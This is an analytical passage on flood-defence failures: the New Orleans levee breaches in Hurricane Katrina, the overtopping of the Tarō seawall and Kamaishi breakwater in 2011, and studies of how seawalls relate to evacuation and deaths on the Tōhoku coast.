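Several teams investigated, and all of them, including the Corps's own, blamed bad design for the canal breaches. The Corps set up the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), with more than 150 engineers and scientists, and the civil engineers' panel reviewed its work. Seed, Bea and colleagues (2006) led the Independent Levee Investigation Team from the University of California, Berkeley, with part of its funding from the National Science Foundation. Louisiana's transport department sponsored Team Louisiana, led by Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, which reported in February 2007.

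The investigations differed on some of the mechanics. The civil engineers' panel placed the 17th Street slide in the soft clay, while Robert Bea, one of the Berkeley leaders, stressed a weak layer of peat. Team Louisiana used sonar near the same breach and found that the steel sheets ended 10 feet below sea level, not 17 feet as the Corps had said.

Lieutenant General Carl Strock, the commander of the Corps, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2006 that the Corps had not known a wall could fail the way the New Orleans walls did. But Andersen and colleagues point out that the Corps had loaded an I-wall with water in a full-scale test in 1985. The wall moved nearly three inches at ground level, and the 1988 report on the test warned that failure "may have been imminent". In the late 1990s, computer modelling of the same test showed water entering a crack behind the wall and adding to the pressure.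 Nobody went back to check the existing walls. Strock may have been describing what his designers knew, but the Corps's own researchers knew more. Team Louisiana concluded that most of the failures were foreseeable and that preventing them would have cost a fraction of what the repairs cost.

The inquiries disagreed most about blame. According to Katrina Reader's *We look back to learn better how to go forward*, Raymond Seed told reporters that people died "because mistakes were made" and because safety had given way to efficiency and lower cost, not because the storm was too big for the system or because water overtopped the levees. The civil engineers' panel criticized the design almost as harshly, but wrote that Katrina "simply overwhelmed" the system and that no one person or decision was to blame.

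The best check on Seed's claim is a modelling exercise in which the Corps estimated what the storm would have done had the levees and floodwalls held and the pumps worked. Nearly two-thirds of the deaths would not have happened, and damage to homes, businesses and public buildings would have been about $10bn instead of $21bn. Even $10bn would have been the worst property loss in the city's history.

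The comparison assumes both that the walls held and that the pumps kept running. Some pumps would have stopped even behind sound walls, because the power failed and the operators had left, so the estimate overstates what sound walls alone would have saved. It also leaves out damage to roads, water mains and power lines, which would have been much lower without the breaches. Applied to the 1,118 deaths that Louisiana had confirmed by August 2006, the estimate implies that roughly 400 people would have died from rain and water coming over the levees even if no wall had broken, so Seed was right about most of the deaths but not all of them.

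### Who left, who stayed and who died

In *Reflections on Katrina*, Colten (2025) estimates that about 800,000 people left New Orleans and its surroundings before the storm, while about 100,000 stayed inside the ring of levees. Many of those who stayed had no car.

Counts of the dead vary with the area and the kinds of death they include. In August 2006 Louisiana had 1,118 confirmed dead and another 135 missing and presumed dead. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Introduction and Overview* (2006) gives 1,293 deaths for New Orleans and southern Louisiana. In a dissertation on the deaths, Boyd (2012) counts over 1,500 in Louisiana from the flood's immediate and short-term effects. Totals for the whole storm were long about 1,800, until the National Hurricane Center cut its figure from 1,833 to 1,392 in 2023.

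The most detailed study of where people died is *Loss of life caused by the flooding of New Orleans* (2009), by the Dutch engineer Sebastiaan Jonkman and co-authors at Louisiana State University. It covers 771 deaths for which the place where the body was found was known. According to Newswise's *Flooding and Fatalities Due to Hurricane Katrina*, 518 of these people (67%) died from direct exposure to the flood, mostly by drowning. Another 106 died in hospitals and shelters inside the flooded area, from causes such as lack of medical care, heart attacks and strokes. The other 147 died outside the flooded area.

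The death rate was highest near the large breaches and where the water was deepest. Close to a breach, the water could fill a house to the roof in minutes. Farther away it rose about a foot every ten minutes, enough to fill a room with an eight-foot ceiling in 80 minutes. A healthy adult could get to the attic in that time, but many old or disabled people could not. People over 70 made up 60% of the known deaths in Louisiana, and more than 30 people drowned in one nursing home, St. Rita's. About 52% of the dead were Black and 40% white, and men and women died in equal numbers. Working out each group's risk would also require knowing who had stayed.

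About 1% of the people exposed to the flood died. Jonkman (2007) notes in *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* that this is close to the rate in earlier coastal floods, including the 1953 flood in the Netherlands, and that the New Orleans data do not support the idea that modern floods kill a smaller share of the people they reach. He called the analysis preliminary because the list of deaths was incomplete.

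The Corps estimated that unbroken walls and working pumps would have saved about 700 people. At a 1% death rate, the evacuation would have saved about as many if only 70,000 of the 800,000 people who left would otherwise have been in the water. Evacuees were probably fitter than those who stayed, so their death rate might have been lower. Even so, water covered most of the city, and the evacuation very likely saved more lives than sound walls would have.

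### Reliance or bad engineering

One explanation of the catastrophe is that New Orleans relied on its levees and built behind them, a pattern called the levee effect. Colten takes this view and concludes that a protection system with design limits did not make the city resilient. The other explanation, which Seed put most bluntly, is that the levees were badly built.

Bad engineering caused the breaches. The 17th Street and London Avenue walls failed under less water than their designers had allowed for, and levees of loose fill washed away while clay ones survived. According to the Corps's modelling, bad engineering accounts for up to two-thirds of the deaths and half of the property loss. With well-built levees, a city that relied on them just as heavily would still have had a bad flood that August and probably a few hundred deaths.

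Reliance on the levees explains why there were people and property behind the walls when they broke. If the four walls had fallen beside empty marsh, hardly anyone would have died. Reliance also explains most of the $10bn of damage that would have happened even if the levees had held, because that damage was to property on low ground. A sound system would eventually have met a storm above its design standard, so reliance would have led to a large loss at some later date. But reliance can't explain why the loss came in this storm.

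The shares of the harm due to bad engineering and to development behind the levees don't add up to 100%, because halving either the chance of a breach or the property and people in its path would have halved the expected harm. Bad engineering is a much better explanation for the timing and location of the worst flooding. The idea that levees had made people complacent fits poorly with the weekend before the storm, when roughly eight in nine people left, and local newspapers had been warning residents for years. If the levees gave a false sense of safety, it showed in where people had bought houses and in how little officials had provided for those who couldn't leave.

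Reliance on the levees also contributed to the bad engineering. The Corps used I-walls, which were weaker than a wider levee, because houses filled the land that a wider levee would have needed. Colten holds that the protection system also contributed to the sinking of the suburbs. Sinking ground had lowered the walls of the Industrial Canal by about the same height that the surge rose above them.

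Neither explanation accounts for the danger to people without cars. Bad walls put them in danger in this storm, but a larger storm would have done so even if the walls had been good. Colten counts the poor options for evacuation as one of the disaster's two main lessons, along with the shortcomings of the levees. Buses could have taken many of these people out before the first wall broke.

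## Tarō and Kamaishi: two Japanese barriers overtopped in 2011

On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, people on the north-east coast of Japan had about half an hour between the earthquake and the tsunami, whereas New Orleans had a weekend to prepare for Katrina. The tsunami overtopped two barriers that were famous throughout Japan. One was a 10 m high seawall at Tarō, a fishing town of about 4,300 people. The other was the world's deepest breakwater, across the mouth of the bay at Kamaishi, a steel city further south.

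### Tsunamis and storm surges

A storm surge is seawater that wind and low air pressure pile up against a coast. It rises over hours, and forecasters can follow the storm for days beforehand. A tsunami usually starts when an earthquake moves the sea floor, which lifts or drops all the water above it. A coast near the earthquake may have only minutes to react. The tsunami arrives as a series of waves, often tens of minutes apart, and between them the water drains back to sea with enough force to pull down structures that the incoming wave left standing.

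A tsunami grows as it moves into shallow water. Its height roughly doubles when the depth falls to a sixteenth, because height varies with the fourth root of depth. Takahashi, Kuriyama and colleagues (2011), in *Urgent Survey for 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami Disaster*, used this rule to estimate the wave that reached each port. Their formula for the height at the shore is

H = (h × η⁴)^(1/5)

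where η is the height that a buoy measured offshore and h is the depth of the water there. The formula follows the wave in to the point where the water is only as deep as the wave is high. Off Kamaishi, a buoy in 204 m of water rose 6.7 m, which gives about 13.3 m at the shore.

The rule assumes a straight coast with an even slope. On the Sanriku coast, which includes Iwate Prefecture and part of Miyagi, narrow bays between steep hills squeeze a wave and raise it. In 2011 the sea reached a height of 40.5 m on the hillside at Aneyoshi, a hamlet in the city of Miyako.

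### The tsunamis of 1896, 1933 and 1960

Seventeen recorded tsunamis have reached Tarō since 1611, according to Matanle, Littler and Slay (2019), in *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change*. The 1896 tsunami killed 22,000 to 27,000 people along the coast, depending on the count. At Tarō it was 14.6 m high, destroyed every registered building and killed 1,867 people, about 83% of the town. Japan's Reconstruction Agency gives a similar toll, 1,859, but only 36 survivors. Those figures would mean 98% died, so the 36 probably leaves out people who were away.

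In 1933 a wave of about 10 m destroyed 500 of Tarō's 559 buildings and killed roughly 900 of its 2,773 people.

Aneyoshi lost nearly everyone in both disasters. Its survivors put up a monument and moved uphill, and in 2011 the tsunami swept away no houses there, although the water climbed higher than anywhere else in the city. Tarō stands on a small patch of flat land between steep hills, beside the harbour its fishermen used, and its village chief decided to build a wall.

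The third tsunami came from Chile in 1960, after the largest earthquake ever recorded. It killed 53 people in Ōfunato and 41 in Minamisanriku, both further south, but did little damage in Tarō. Residents credited the wall. The four tsunamis that reached the town between 1934 and 2011 all did minimal damage, which persuaded people that the wall was high enough. But nobody could tell from these small events what would happen in a tsunami as large as the one in 1896.

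### Tarō's Great Wall

Builders started the Tarō wall in 1934, stopped during the war, and finished the original section in the late 1950s. Over the next two decades they added two arms reaching towards the sea, forming an X, and completed the wall by 1978 or 1979. According to Miyako City's *The Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2017), it was 2,433 m long and stood 10 m above sea level. People called it Tarō's Great Wall of China.

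The wall was about as high as the 1933 wave. Matanle and colleagues put its tallest stretches at 13.7 m, still almost a metre below the wave of 1896. Like New Orleans, which once built its levees a foot above the last high water, Tarō's builders protected the town against the most recent disaster, though their grandparents had seen a worse one. Iwate Prefecture later adopted a stricter rule, planning its walls for the highest tsunami known at each place, according to its review of the 2011 damage, *平成23年東北地方太平洋沖地震及び津波災害に関する被害状況及び考察*.

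People built homes between the original wall and the newer seaward arm, on land that had been outside the defences until the 1960s. This was a small-scale levee effect. The town as a whole doesn't show one, because its population fell by more than half after the 1960s as young people left for cities and the birth rate dropped. Tarō had 55% more people in 2011 than in 1933, but many of the newer buildings stood on higher ground further inland.

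Besides the wall, the town had evacuation drills, a disaster radio system, observation cameras and coastal forests. The Jakarta Post's *The towering sea wall legacy of Japan's 2011 tsunami* (2021) describes 44 evacuation routes with solar-powered lights, and roads laid out to give people a clear view as they fled. In 2003, seventy years after the 1933 disaster, Tarō declared itself a "Tsunami Prevention Town". In January 2011, two months before the tsunami, Masaaki Minami, an engineer at Iwate University, began a project with more than 100 residents to design evacuation exercises suited to each person.

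### The first forecasts

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a major tsunami warning and forecast waves of 3 m for Iwate. It had quickly estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 7.9, but the true figure was 9.0, a release of about 45 times as much energy. The agency then raised its forecast twice.

| Time | Forecast for Iwate | Kamaishi's shore wall (4 m) | Tarō's seawall (10 m) |
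|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49 | 3 m | Above the forecast | Above the forecast |
| 15:14 | 6 m | Below the forecast | Above the forecast |
| 15:30 | Over 10 m | Below the forecast | Below the forecast |

The 6 m forecast came two minutes after the buoy off Kamaishi had risen 6.7 m. The sea reached Kamaishi at about 15:21, and the tide gauge in Miyako recorded a wave of at least 8.5 m at 15:26. The water was already ashore by the time the agency forecast more than 10 m. Some places never received the updates because the earthquake had cut their communications.

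For 25 minutes, anyone in either town who compared the forecast with the nearest wall had reason to think the wall would hold. At Tarō this was true until after the wave came. Relying on the comparison was a mistake even with the information available at 14:49, because a forecast for a whole prefecture is a poor guide to a particular bay. Troncoso Parady, Tran and Gilmour note in *Of earthquakes, tsunamis and seawalls* that staying put might be rational for somebody certain of the forecast, but that forecasts of once-in-a-thousand-year events are unreliable. They also found signs, in a survey of survivors by Japan's land ministry, that people near walls higher than the forecast left later.

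Seismologists had expected a major earthquake, and one group put the chance of one between magnitude 8.1 and 8.3 within 30 years at 99%. About three-quarters of the region's seawalls were designed for a tsunami from an earthquake of about magnitude 8, but the 2011 tsunami was far larger.

### Tarō on 11 March

After the warning, crews closed 18 floodgates and sluice gates in the Tarō area. The tsunami then went over all three parts of the wall. Its official height at Tarō was 15.75 m, a mark on the fishing cooperative's tower shows 17.3 m, and Miyako City gives 16.6 m for the water in the built-up area. By any of these measures, the water rose more than 5 m above most of the wall.

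The original wall stayed up, but water pouring over it wrecked buildings behind. The seaward arm collapsed, leaving the homes between it and the original wall open to the sea. Matanle and colleagues think the collapse probably released a surge like that from a failed dam, which would have hit those homes faster than water spilling over a standing wall. In Takahashi and colleagues' survey of the coast, the most typical cause of failure was scouring, in which fast water digs out the ground that supports a structure. Several floodwalls in New Orleans had fallen in the same way. Across Iwate, the tsunami damaged about 14 km of the 25 km of finished seawall under the land ministry and completely destroyed 5 km.

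The tsunami destroyed 979 buildings in Tarō. Matanle and colleagues count 166 deaths, or 3.9% of the town, while Miyako City counts 181 residents. The city's figure probably includes missing people, because International Business Times' *Towering Sea Wall Legacy of Japan's 2011 Tsunami* gives 140 dead and 41 missing, a total of 181.

| Tsunami | Height at Tarō | Deaths in Tarō | Share of the town |
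|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 14.6 m | About 1,860 | About 83% |
| 1933 | 10.1 m | About 900 | About 33% |
| 2011 | About 16 m | 166 to 181 | About 4% |

The tsunamis that hit Tarō in 1896 and 2011 were about the same height, but the share of residents who died in 2011 was about a twentieth of the share in 1896. At the 1896 rate, more than 3,500 people would have died in 2011.

The difference is hard to attribute to the wall because much else had changed too. The earlier tsunamis came after dark, while the one in 2011 came on a Friday afternoon. In 2011 people had loudspeaker warnings, marked routes and drills, and many of them lived inland or in stronger steel and concrete buildings. The 2011 percentage also counts residents whose homes were never in danger. The death rate among people on the low ground that day was higher than 4%, but nobody knows exactly how many were there.

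Kuwagasaki, another district of Miyako, had no seawall. The tsunami destroyed almost everything on its flat land and killed 57 residents, fewer than a third as many as in Tarō. A large wall clearly did not guarantee a low death toll, but the comparison is inconclusive without knowing how many people were on low ground in each district and how long they had to leave.

### What residents said about the wall

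Kumiko Motoda, a tour guide, told the news agency AFP that Tarō "had built a perfect town to prevent disaster". According to The Jakarta Post, people there assumed the walls would withstand almost anything.

The most specific account is from Satoshi Itō, who owned a hotel near the harbour and filmed the wave from an upper floor. After the warnings, he saw people milling around behind the wall and shouted to them. He said they had felt the earthquake, but the wall blocked their view of the sea and they felt safe. He also said that the areas immediately behind the walls had the most deaths, while people who could see the wave had run for the hills.

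The wall could have delayed evacuation by making people confident and by blocking their view of the sea. Itō's account supports both explanations but cannot show how much each contributed. Cameras or windows in the wall could fix the blocked view without persuading anyone to distrust the wall. People close to the wall would have been at more risk whether or not they trusted it, because the water there was deep and fast and the way uphill was longer.

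Age matters as well. A third of Tarō's people were 65 or older, and 64% of the dead across Miyako were over 60. Some of those who stayed at home could not have climbed a hill in half an hour, so their deaths don't show whether they trusted the wall.

Kahoku Shimpo's *How building the Great Wall invited negligence* reports that the belief spread after the disaster that a strong wall had made people careless. A belief formed after a catastrophe is weak evidence of what people thought before it, and the drills, the 44 routes and the January project don't suggest that the town had forgotten about tsunamis. More likely, residents knew what to do in a large tsunami but, with a 3 m forecast and a 10 m wall, decided that this one wasn't large.

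The wall at Tarō probably prevented some damage from smaller tsunamis, and it may have held the sea back for a short time in 2011. Its seaward arm also encouraged people to build homes in a dangerous area, and the wall almost certainly led to some deaths by delaying evacuation. Nobody has measured the lives saved or lost, so nobody can say whether more or fewer people in the town would have died without it.

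### The Kamaishi breakwater

Kamaishi's main barrier stood in the sea. Work on it began in 1978, and Iwate Prefecture dates its completion to fiscal 2008. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Japan revives a sea barrier that failed to hold* (2011), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the cost at nearly $1.6bn.

The Kamaishi breakwater had two arms, 990 m and 670 m long, with a gap of about 300 m for ships. *Failure Mechanism of Kamaishi Breakwaters due to the Great East Japan Earthquake*, by Arikawa, Sato and colleagues, describes how engineers laid a mound of rubble on the sea floor, which was up to 63 m deep, and set concrete boxes called caissons on top. The caissons stood about 6 m above the water, and the largest weighed about 36,000 tons. A submerged barrier in the gap rose to 19 m below the surface to let less water through.

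The designers planned for two loads, the 1896 tsunami and very large storm waves, and the storm waves turned out to be the harder test of the stability of the breakwater's caissons. The breakwater was supposed to lower the water inside the bay enough for a 4 m seawall along the shore to stop the rest. The two defences were not independent, because the shore wall would fail too if the breakwater let too much water through.

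Kamaishi doesn't fit the levee effect, at least in its usual form. The government also meant the breakwater to create a modern port that would attract new companies, but the steel industry was leaving, and the city's population fell from about 100,000 in the early 1970s to under 40,000 by 2011. Some businesses and residents may have stayed near the harbour because of the breakwater, but fewer people lived behind it when it was finished than when work started.

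Eleven months before the disaster, the land ministry announced that the Kamaishi breakwater had been effective against a small tsunami from Chile in February 2010. Tohoku Regional Development Bureau's *2010年チリ地震津波 湾口防波堤の効果を確認* (2010) calculated that the water in Kamaishi would have risen 0.7 m without the breakwater, rather than 0.6 m, and described this as a cut of about 20%. The ministry had a song about the breakwater, "Protecting Us for a Hundred Years". Yoshinari Gokita, who worked on its construction for ten years, said the builders used to boast that everyone would be absolutely safe as long as it was there.

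### Whether the breakwater failed at once

In the popular account, as the Star-Advertiser reports it, the breakwater "largely crumpled" under the first wave and left Kamaishi defenceless. A video taken from a ministry building on the harbour supports this. Water pours over the breakwater, a man says it is failing completely, and minutes later the sea is in the town. When the wave drains away, the top of the breakwater is in fragments.

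Arikawa and colleagues list 63 caissons in the northern arm and the deep part of the southern arm. After the tsunami, 26 of these had slid off the mound, 20 were leaning and 17 were undamaged. Only one of the 13 caissons in the ship gap's submerged barrier remained.

The breakwater was therefore badly broken by the end of the day, but its effect on the town depended on when it broke. Port and Airport Research Institute's *東北地方太平洋沖地震津波による釜石港津波防波堤の被災要因の検討* (2011), an early assessment of the causes, reports from the local harbour office's observations that a considerable part of the breakwater was still there after the first and largest wave, and that the caissons moved further with each later one. The breakwater could thus have reduced the wave that did most of the harm before falling apart, though this would have been hard to see while water poured over the top.

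Arikawa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the difference in water level between the two sides of the breakwater. The institute calculated that the sea was about 10.8 m above normal outside the southern arm and 2.6 m above normal inside it, a difference of 8.2 m. Under this load, the factor of safety against sliding was about 1.19 for the deep caissons and 0.95 for the shallow ones, low enough for them to slide.

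The deep caissons should then have held, but many of them moved. The team found two further effects using a one-twentieth-scale model. Water falling over the top lowered the pressure behind a caisson by up to about 10%, which added to the push. Removing the rubble under the landward edge, over a tenth of the caisson's length, cut the friction by about a quarter, which alone would lower a factor of 1.19 to about 0.89. Six caissons in the shallow part of the northern arm were undamaged, and five of them stood on mats installed to increase friction.

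### How much it lowered the water

No one could measure what the tsunami would have done without the breakwater, so every estimate comes from a computer model. The first, the Port and Airport Research Institute's *釜石港における津波被害の数値計算による再現結果* (2011), appeared less than three weeks after the disaster. The institute took the wave recorded by the offshore buoy and simulated its path into the bay on a 12.5 m grid, once with the breakwater and once without it.

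In the institute's simulations, the water at the harbour tide gauge reached 13.7 m without the breakwater and 8.0 m with it. The breakwater also lowered the highest point the water reached along a river in the town from 20.2 m to 10.0 m. The institute checked the run that included the breakwater against water marks of 6.9 m and 9.0 m on a building beside the gauge. It also calculated that the water reached 4 m, the height of the shore wall, six minutes later with the breakwater than without it.

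Other teams repeated the exercise.

| Model | Height without breakwater | Height with breakwater | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port and Airport Research Institute | 13.7 m | 8.0 m | About 40% |
| JAMSTEC, Japan's marine science agency | 12.4 m | 7.3 m | About 40% |
| Kyoto University, simpler model | – | – | 20–35% |
| Kyoto University, full 3D model | – | – | 20–50% |

The JAMSTEC figures come from *岩手県釜石港における東北地方太平洋沖地震の津波シミュレーション* (2011), and the Kyoto ones from Yoneyama, Mori and Miwa (2012), in *Numerical Analysis of the 2011 off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake*. Both teams assumed that the breakwater never broke, which makes it look more effective than it was. Tomita, Yeom and colleagues (2012), in *Breakwater Effects on Tsunami Inundation Reduction*, found that even the damaged breakwater reduced the flooded area and the water height, because some of the caissons stayed in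 place. *Investigation of Hydrodynamic Parameters and the Effects of Breakwaters* (2015) compared an intact breakwater, a damaged one and none at all, and found that the damaged one provided only part of the benefit. Currents could also be stronger where water passed through the gaps.

The institute had belonged until 2001 to the land ministry, which built the breakwater. It was still under the ministry's authority and employed former ministry officials. Seisuke Fujisawa, part-owner of a cement company that had profited from the construction, told the Star-Advertiser that a body with such close ties would never call the breakwater a failure. The newspaper also reported that JAMSTEC researchers, who had no such ties, had found no significant effect on the height or arrival of the first wave. This contradicts JAMSTEC's published simulation, which shows a 40% reduction. Two groups in the agency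 may have reached different answers. Mizuho Ishida, who led the research according to the newspaper, said nobody could know exactly what happened, because the only wave data came from so far offshore.

The models are not fully independent, because all the teams in the table fitted their waves to the same buoy. The Kyoto team's results also differed from the water marks on land by up to 30%. The best independent evidence comes from surveyors. Mori, Yoneyama and Miwa report in *Numerical modeling of Kamaishi offshore tsunami barrier against Tohoku earthquake tsunami* that water marks inside the breakwater were 30–40% lower than those nearby. Neighbouring bays have different shapes, so part of that gap would have existed without the breakwater. Together, the evidence makes some reduction very likely, probably between a fifth and a half. The evidence for the six-minute delay is much weaker and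 comes essentially from one institute's model.

The lower water was still twice as high as the shore wall, and the earthquake had dropped the ground at the head of the bay by about 0.6 m. Nearly the whole city centre flooded. According to Iwate Prefecture, however, the sea carried away most of the buildings only in a fairly limited strip close to the shore, and the buildings lost there were mostly wooden. This would be expected if the breakwater had weakened the wave without stopping it. The Kyoto models gave different results on whether it had also slowed the current much, which matters because fast water does more damage than slow water of the same depth.

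### The bay next door

The breakwater may have made things worse for neighbouring communities. While planning it in the 1970s, officials commissioned experiments at Tohoku University, which showed that it would send more water towards Ryōishi, in the next bay north. A 1976 report estimated that waves there would be 20% higher. Akira Mano, who helped with the experiments as a student, said that protecting Ryōishi became a condition of building the breakwater, and the district got a seawall about 9 m high.

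In 2011 waves of about 18 m struck Ryōishi and killed 45 of its 600 people. If the Kamaishi breakwater made the wave there 20% higher, it would have been about 15 m without the breakwater and would still have gone well over the wall. But an extra 3 m of water can destroy a house that would otherwise only be damaged, or stop someone from reaching safe ground. Shigeo Takahashi, the institute's president, did not believe that the effect was significant, but he admitted that his staff had done only a rough analysis and did not plan a full one. White had described levee districts on American rivers raising the water on one another in the same way.

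### Who ran in Kamaishi

The tsunami killed 935 Kamaishi residents, according to the Star-Advertiser. Most people on low ground in the city centre were within a couple of hundred yards of an evacuation stairway, a three-minute walk. They had 35 minutes to reach it, but many chose not to go. The mayor, Takenori Noda, said that loudspeakers had broadcast a warning for everyone to flee, but he thought the breakwater had given people an unconscious false sense of security.

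False security would have increased deaths, while lower water would have reduced them. If the breakwater cut the chance of dying by a third for anyone caught in the flood, raising the number of people caught by more than half would still have increased total deaths, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Neither number is known for Kamaishi. Some people stayed because of the 3 m forecast, the shore wall or their own frailty, and would have stayed without any breakwater. The extra six minutes, if they were real, helped only those who started evacuating late.

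Unosumai, a district north of Ryōishi, lost more people than any other part of Kamaishi, but it wasn't behind the breakwater. It faces Ōtsuchi Bay and had a 6.4 m seawall, more than half of which gave way, according to Iwate Prefecture. The breakwater therefore can't be blamed for all of the city's deaths.

A two-storey disaster prevention centre opened in Unosumai in 2010. The city had not designated it as a tsunami refuge, and the official refuges were on higher ground. But residents had used it in evacuation drills, partly to spare older people the climb, and on 11 March many went there. The water filled the building almost to the ceiling of the upper floor. Estimates of the dead range from about 160 to over 200, and only a few dozen people inside survived.

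Pupils from the district's elementary and junior high schools ran to the refuge they had planned to use, judged that it wasn't high enough, and went further up. They had practised evacuating for years in a programme led by Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, who taught children not to trust the hazard map, which showed their schools outside the flood zone. Across Kamaishi, almost all elementary and junior high school pupils survived, which newspapers called the Kamaishi Miracle. Troncoso Parady and colleagues attribute their survival to *tendenko*, an old Sanriku maxim that tells each person to run for high ground at once without stopping to help others. The advice works best when families agree on it in advance, because then parents don't go back for children who have already left.

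The pupils and the people in the centre lived in the same district, heard the same warnings and faced the same wave. They differed in age, and the children had teachers to lead them, so practice can't fully explain the different outcomes. But the people in the centre had also practised, and their drills had taught them to go to a building on low ground.

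## Wall height, evacuation and deaths along the Tōhoku coast

Two famous barriers can't show what seawalls did along the whole coast. Several teams have since compared towns and neighbourhoods with tall walls, low walls or none, and their findings look contradictory. Places with tall walls suffered less destruction, and people near walls evacuated more slowly, yet one team found that walls made no difference to the death rate.

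### Four tsunamis in one model

Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests*, gathered records of the 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011 tsunamis in the coastal municipalities of Iwate and Miyagi. For each place they calculated a death rate (the share of residents dead or missing) and a damage rate (the share of homes destroyed). They then tried to predict both rates from the height the water reached, the area it flooded, seawall height, coastal forest area, the year and several other variables.

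The team tried seven kinds of model and chose a random forest. A decision tree sorts records with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the water rose above 10 m, and predicts the average of each group. A random forest grows many trees, each from a random resample of the records and with a random choice of variables at each split, and averages their predictions. It can fit a relationship that rises and then falls, but it doesn't give a single number for the effect of a wall. To see that effect, the team varied the wall height in the model, kept everything else as recorded, and plotted the average prediction at each height.

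Predicted damage was highest where walls were about 5 m high and fell as walls got taller. Death rates showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Purdue University (2016), where Nateghi worked, reported that another 10 m of wall, enough to double the height of a wall like Tarō's, was associated with a fall of only about 5 to 6% in the destruction rate.

In Tohoku University's *Seawalls, forests show mixed effectiveness at reducing deaths, damage from tsunami* (2016), co-author Seth Guikema attributed the peak to low walls that encourage people to build homes in vulnerable areas but protect those homes too little. This would be a levee effect, but the data don't record where people built after a wall went up. Low walls may also have been common in places that flood badly for other reasons. Miyagi's walls were lower on average than Iwate's, and southern Miyagi is a broad plain where high ground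 can be far away. The model partly accounts for this by including the type of coast.

*Hard-adaptive measures can increase vulnerability to storm surge and tsunami hazards* (Logan, Guikema and Bricker, 2018) explores the mechanism by combining a tsunami model with a model of land-use change. In the simulations, walls could give a false sense of security and leave a place more vulnerable over time, while greater awareness of the hazard reduced vulnerability. The result depends on assumptions about where people build, so it shows that the levee effect could happen on this coast rather than that it did.

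Nateghi and colleagues tested the random forest by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the records and predicting them from the rest. Its predictions of the damage rate were off by 13.9 percentage points on average, against 23.6 for guessing the mean. For the death rate, they were off by 5.5 points, against 8.8. Compared with guessing the mean, the forest reduced squared error, which gives large misses more weight, by about 60% for damage but only 41% for deaths. It also underestimated death rates above 30%, and the team suspected that it lacked important variables, such as how well warnings worked.

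Apart from six cases in 1960, every seawall in the data is from the 2011 tsunami. Comparing places with and without walls therefore largely means comparing 2011 with earlier years, and much else had changed by then, as it had at Tarō. The 1896 and 2011 tsunamis destroyed similar shares of homes, but the death rate was much higher in 1896, when the earthquake's shaking was so weak that many people did not flee. Better evacuation explains the lower death rate in 2011 more easily than walls do, because walls that kept the water out would also have saved houses. Walls may still have offset some of the extra height of the 2011 waves.

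Nateghi and colleagues thought their data could "end the debate" over seawalls. Obringer and Nateghi (2019) then reanalysed the same records in *Multivariate Modeling for Sustainable and Resilient Infrastructure Systems and Communities*, using a method that predicts deaths and damage together. This improved the predictions of deaths, and wall height no longer seemed to be a key predictor. Wall height could add little to the predictions and still have a real effect, but if its estimated importance depends that much on the choice of algorithm, the debate is still open.

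### How quickly people left

Jeremy Bricker, another co-author, thought walls were unlikely to have hampered evacuation, partly because wall height mattered less for predicting deaths than for predicting damage. This evidence is indirect and comes from the weaker of the two models. Troncoso Parady and colleagues examined evacuation directly in *Effect of seawalls on tsunami evacuation departure* (2018), using the land ministry's survey of survivors.

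Carolyn Crist of Reuters Health reported that researchers analysed answers from 6,600 residents of 23 municipalities in Iwate and Miyagi. Of these residents, 68% had evacuated promptly, as had 78% of those who lived within a kilometre of the coast. The researchers called a wall "effective" if it was higher than the latest tsunami forecast, so a wall could stop being "effective" when the forecast rose. An effective wall reduced the likelihood of prompt evacuation by 30%.

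The 30% comes from a Cox model, a method for studying how long something takes to happen. At each moment, the model estimates the rate at which people who haven't yet left are leaving. Statisticians call this rate the hazard, even when the event isn't dangerous. A hazard ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. A ratio of 0.7 would mean that, at any moment, people near an effective wall were leaving at 70% of the rate of otherwise similar people.

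Suppose that, without an effective wall, 5% of the people still at home leave each minute. After 20 minutes, 64% have left. A ratio of 0.7 lowers the rate to 3.5% a minute, so 51% have left by then and 13 more people in every 100 are still at home. Crist described the finding as a 30% fall in the odds of leaving, but the odds are the number of people who have left divided by the number who haven't, and in this example they fall by about 42%.

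The survey excluded the dead, which can bias its results in either direction. In a hypothetical pair of towns with 100 people each, one with a wall and one without, 60 people leave each town and 40 stay. Of those who stay, 30 die in the open town and 10 in the walled town, because the wall weakens the water. Among survivors, 60 of 70 (86%) in the open town had evacuated, compared with 60 of 90 (67%) in the walled town. The wall would appear to have discouraged evacuation, even though the same number of people left each town and the difference arose because more of those who stayed behind the wall survived.

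Suppose people did stay because of the wall, and it then failed. If 50 people left the walled town and 40 of the 50 who stayed died, 50 of the 60 survivors (83%) would have left. That is almost the same share as in the open town, so the survey would barely show the harm.

Those death rates are far higher than the 2011 average of around 3.5% among the roughly 602,000 people who lived in the area that the tsunami flooded. Even if everyone who died had stayed put, counting them would lower the share who left promptly only from 68% to about 66%. The bias could be much larger in the worst-hit towns, where more than a tenth of the population died.

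The definition of an effective wall also combines wall height with the forecast, so a wall can count as effective because it is tall or because the forecast is low. A forecast of 3 m might have kept people at home even without a wall.

Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, used 10,384 responses to a ministry survey from August 2011, covering six prefectures. They acknowledged that their results describe "evacuating and surviving", because the data did not include people who died. People who had heard a warning or had prepared for a tsunami were more likely to leave, and the researchers estimated that each minute's delay in the warning cut the share who left and survived by about 3%. They did not include wall height as a variable, and their model explained little of the variation between individuals.

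Surveys in places that the 2011 tsunami devastated leave out the people who died. Numazu, far to the south-west, was not devastated, and 311 residents of two adjoining areas there, one with a seawall and one without, answered a questionnaire. Most knew about the tsunami risk, but those behind the wall were less likely to have read the hazard map carefully or chosen a place to evacuate to. This supports the idea that walls reduce preparation, although the two areas may have differed in other ways.

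Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 residents of Shingū about how their sense of which places were dangerous affected their response to the 2025 Kamchatka tsunami, when they felt no shaking.

### Deaths and social ties

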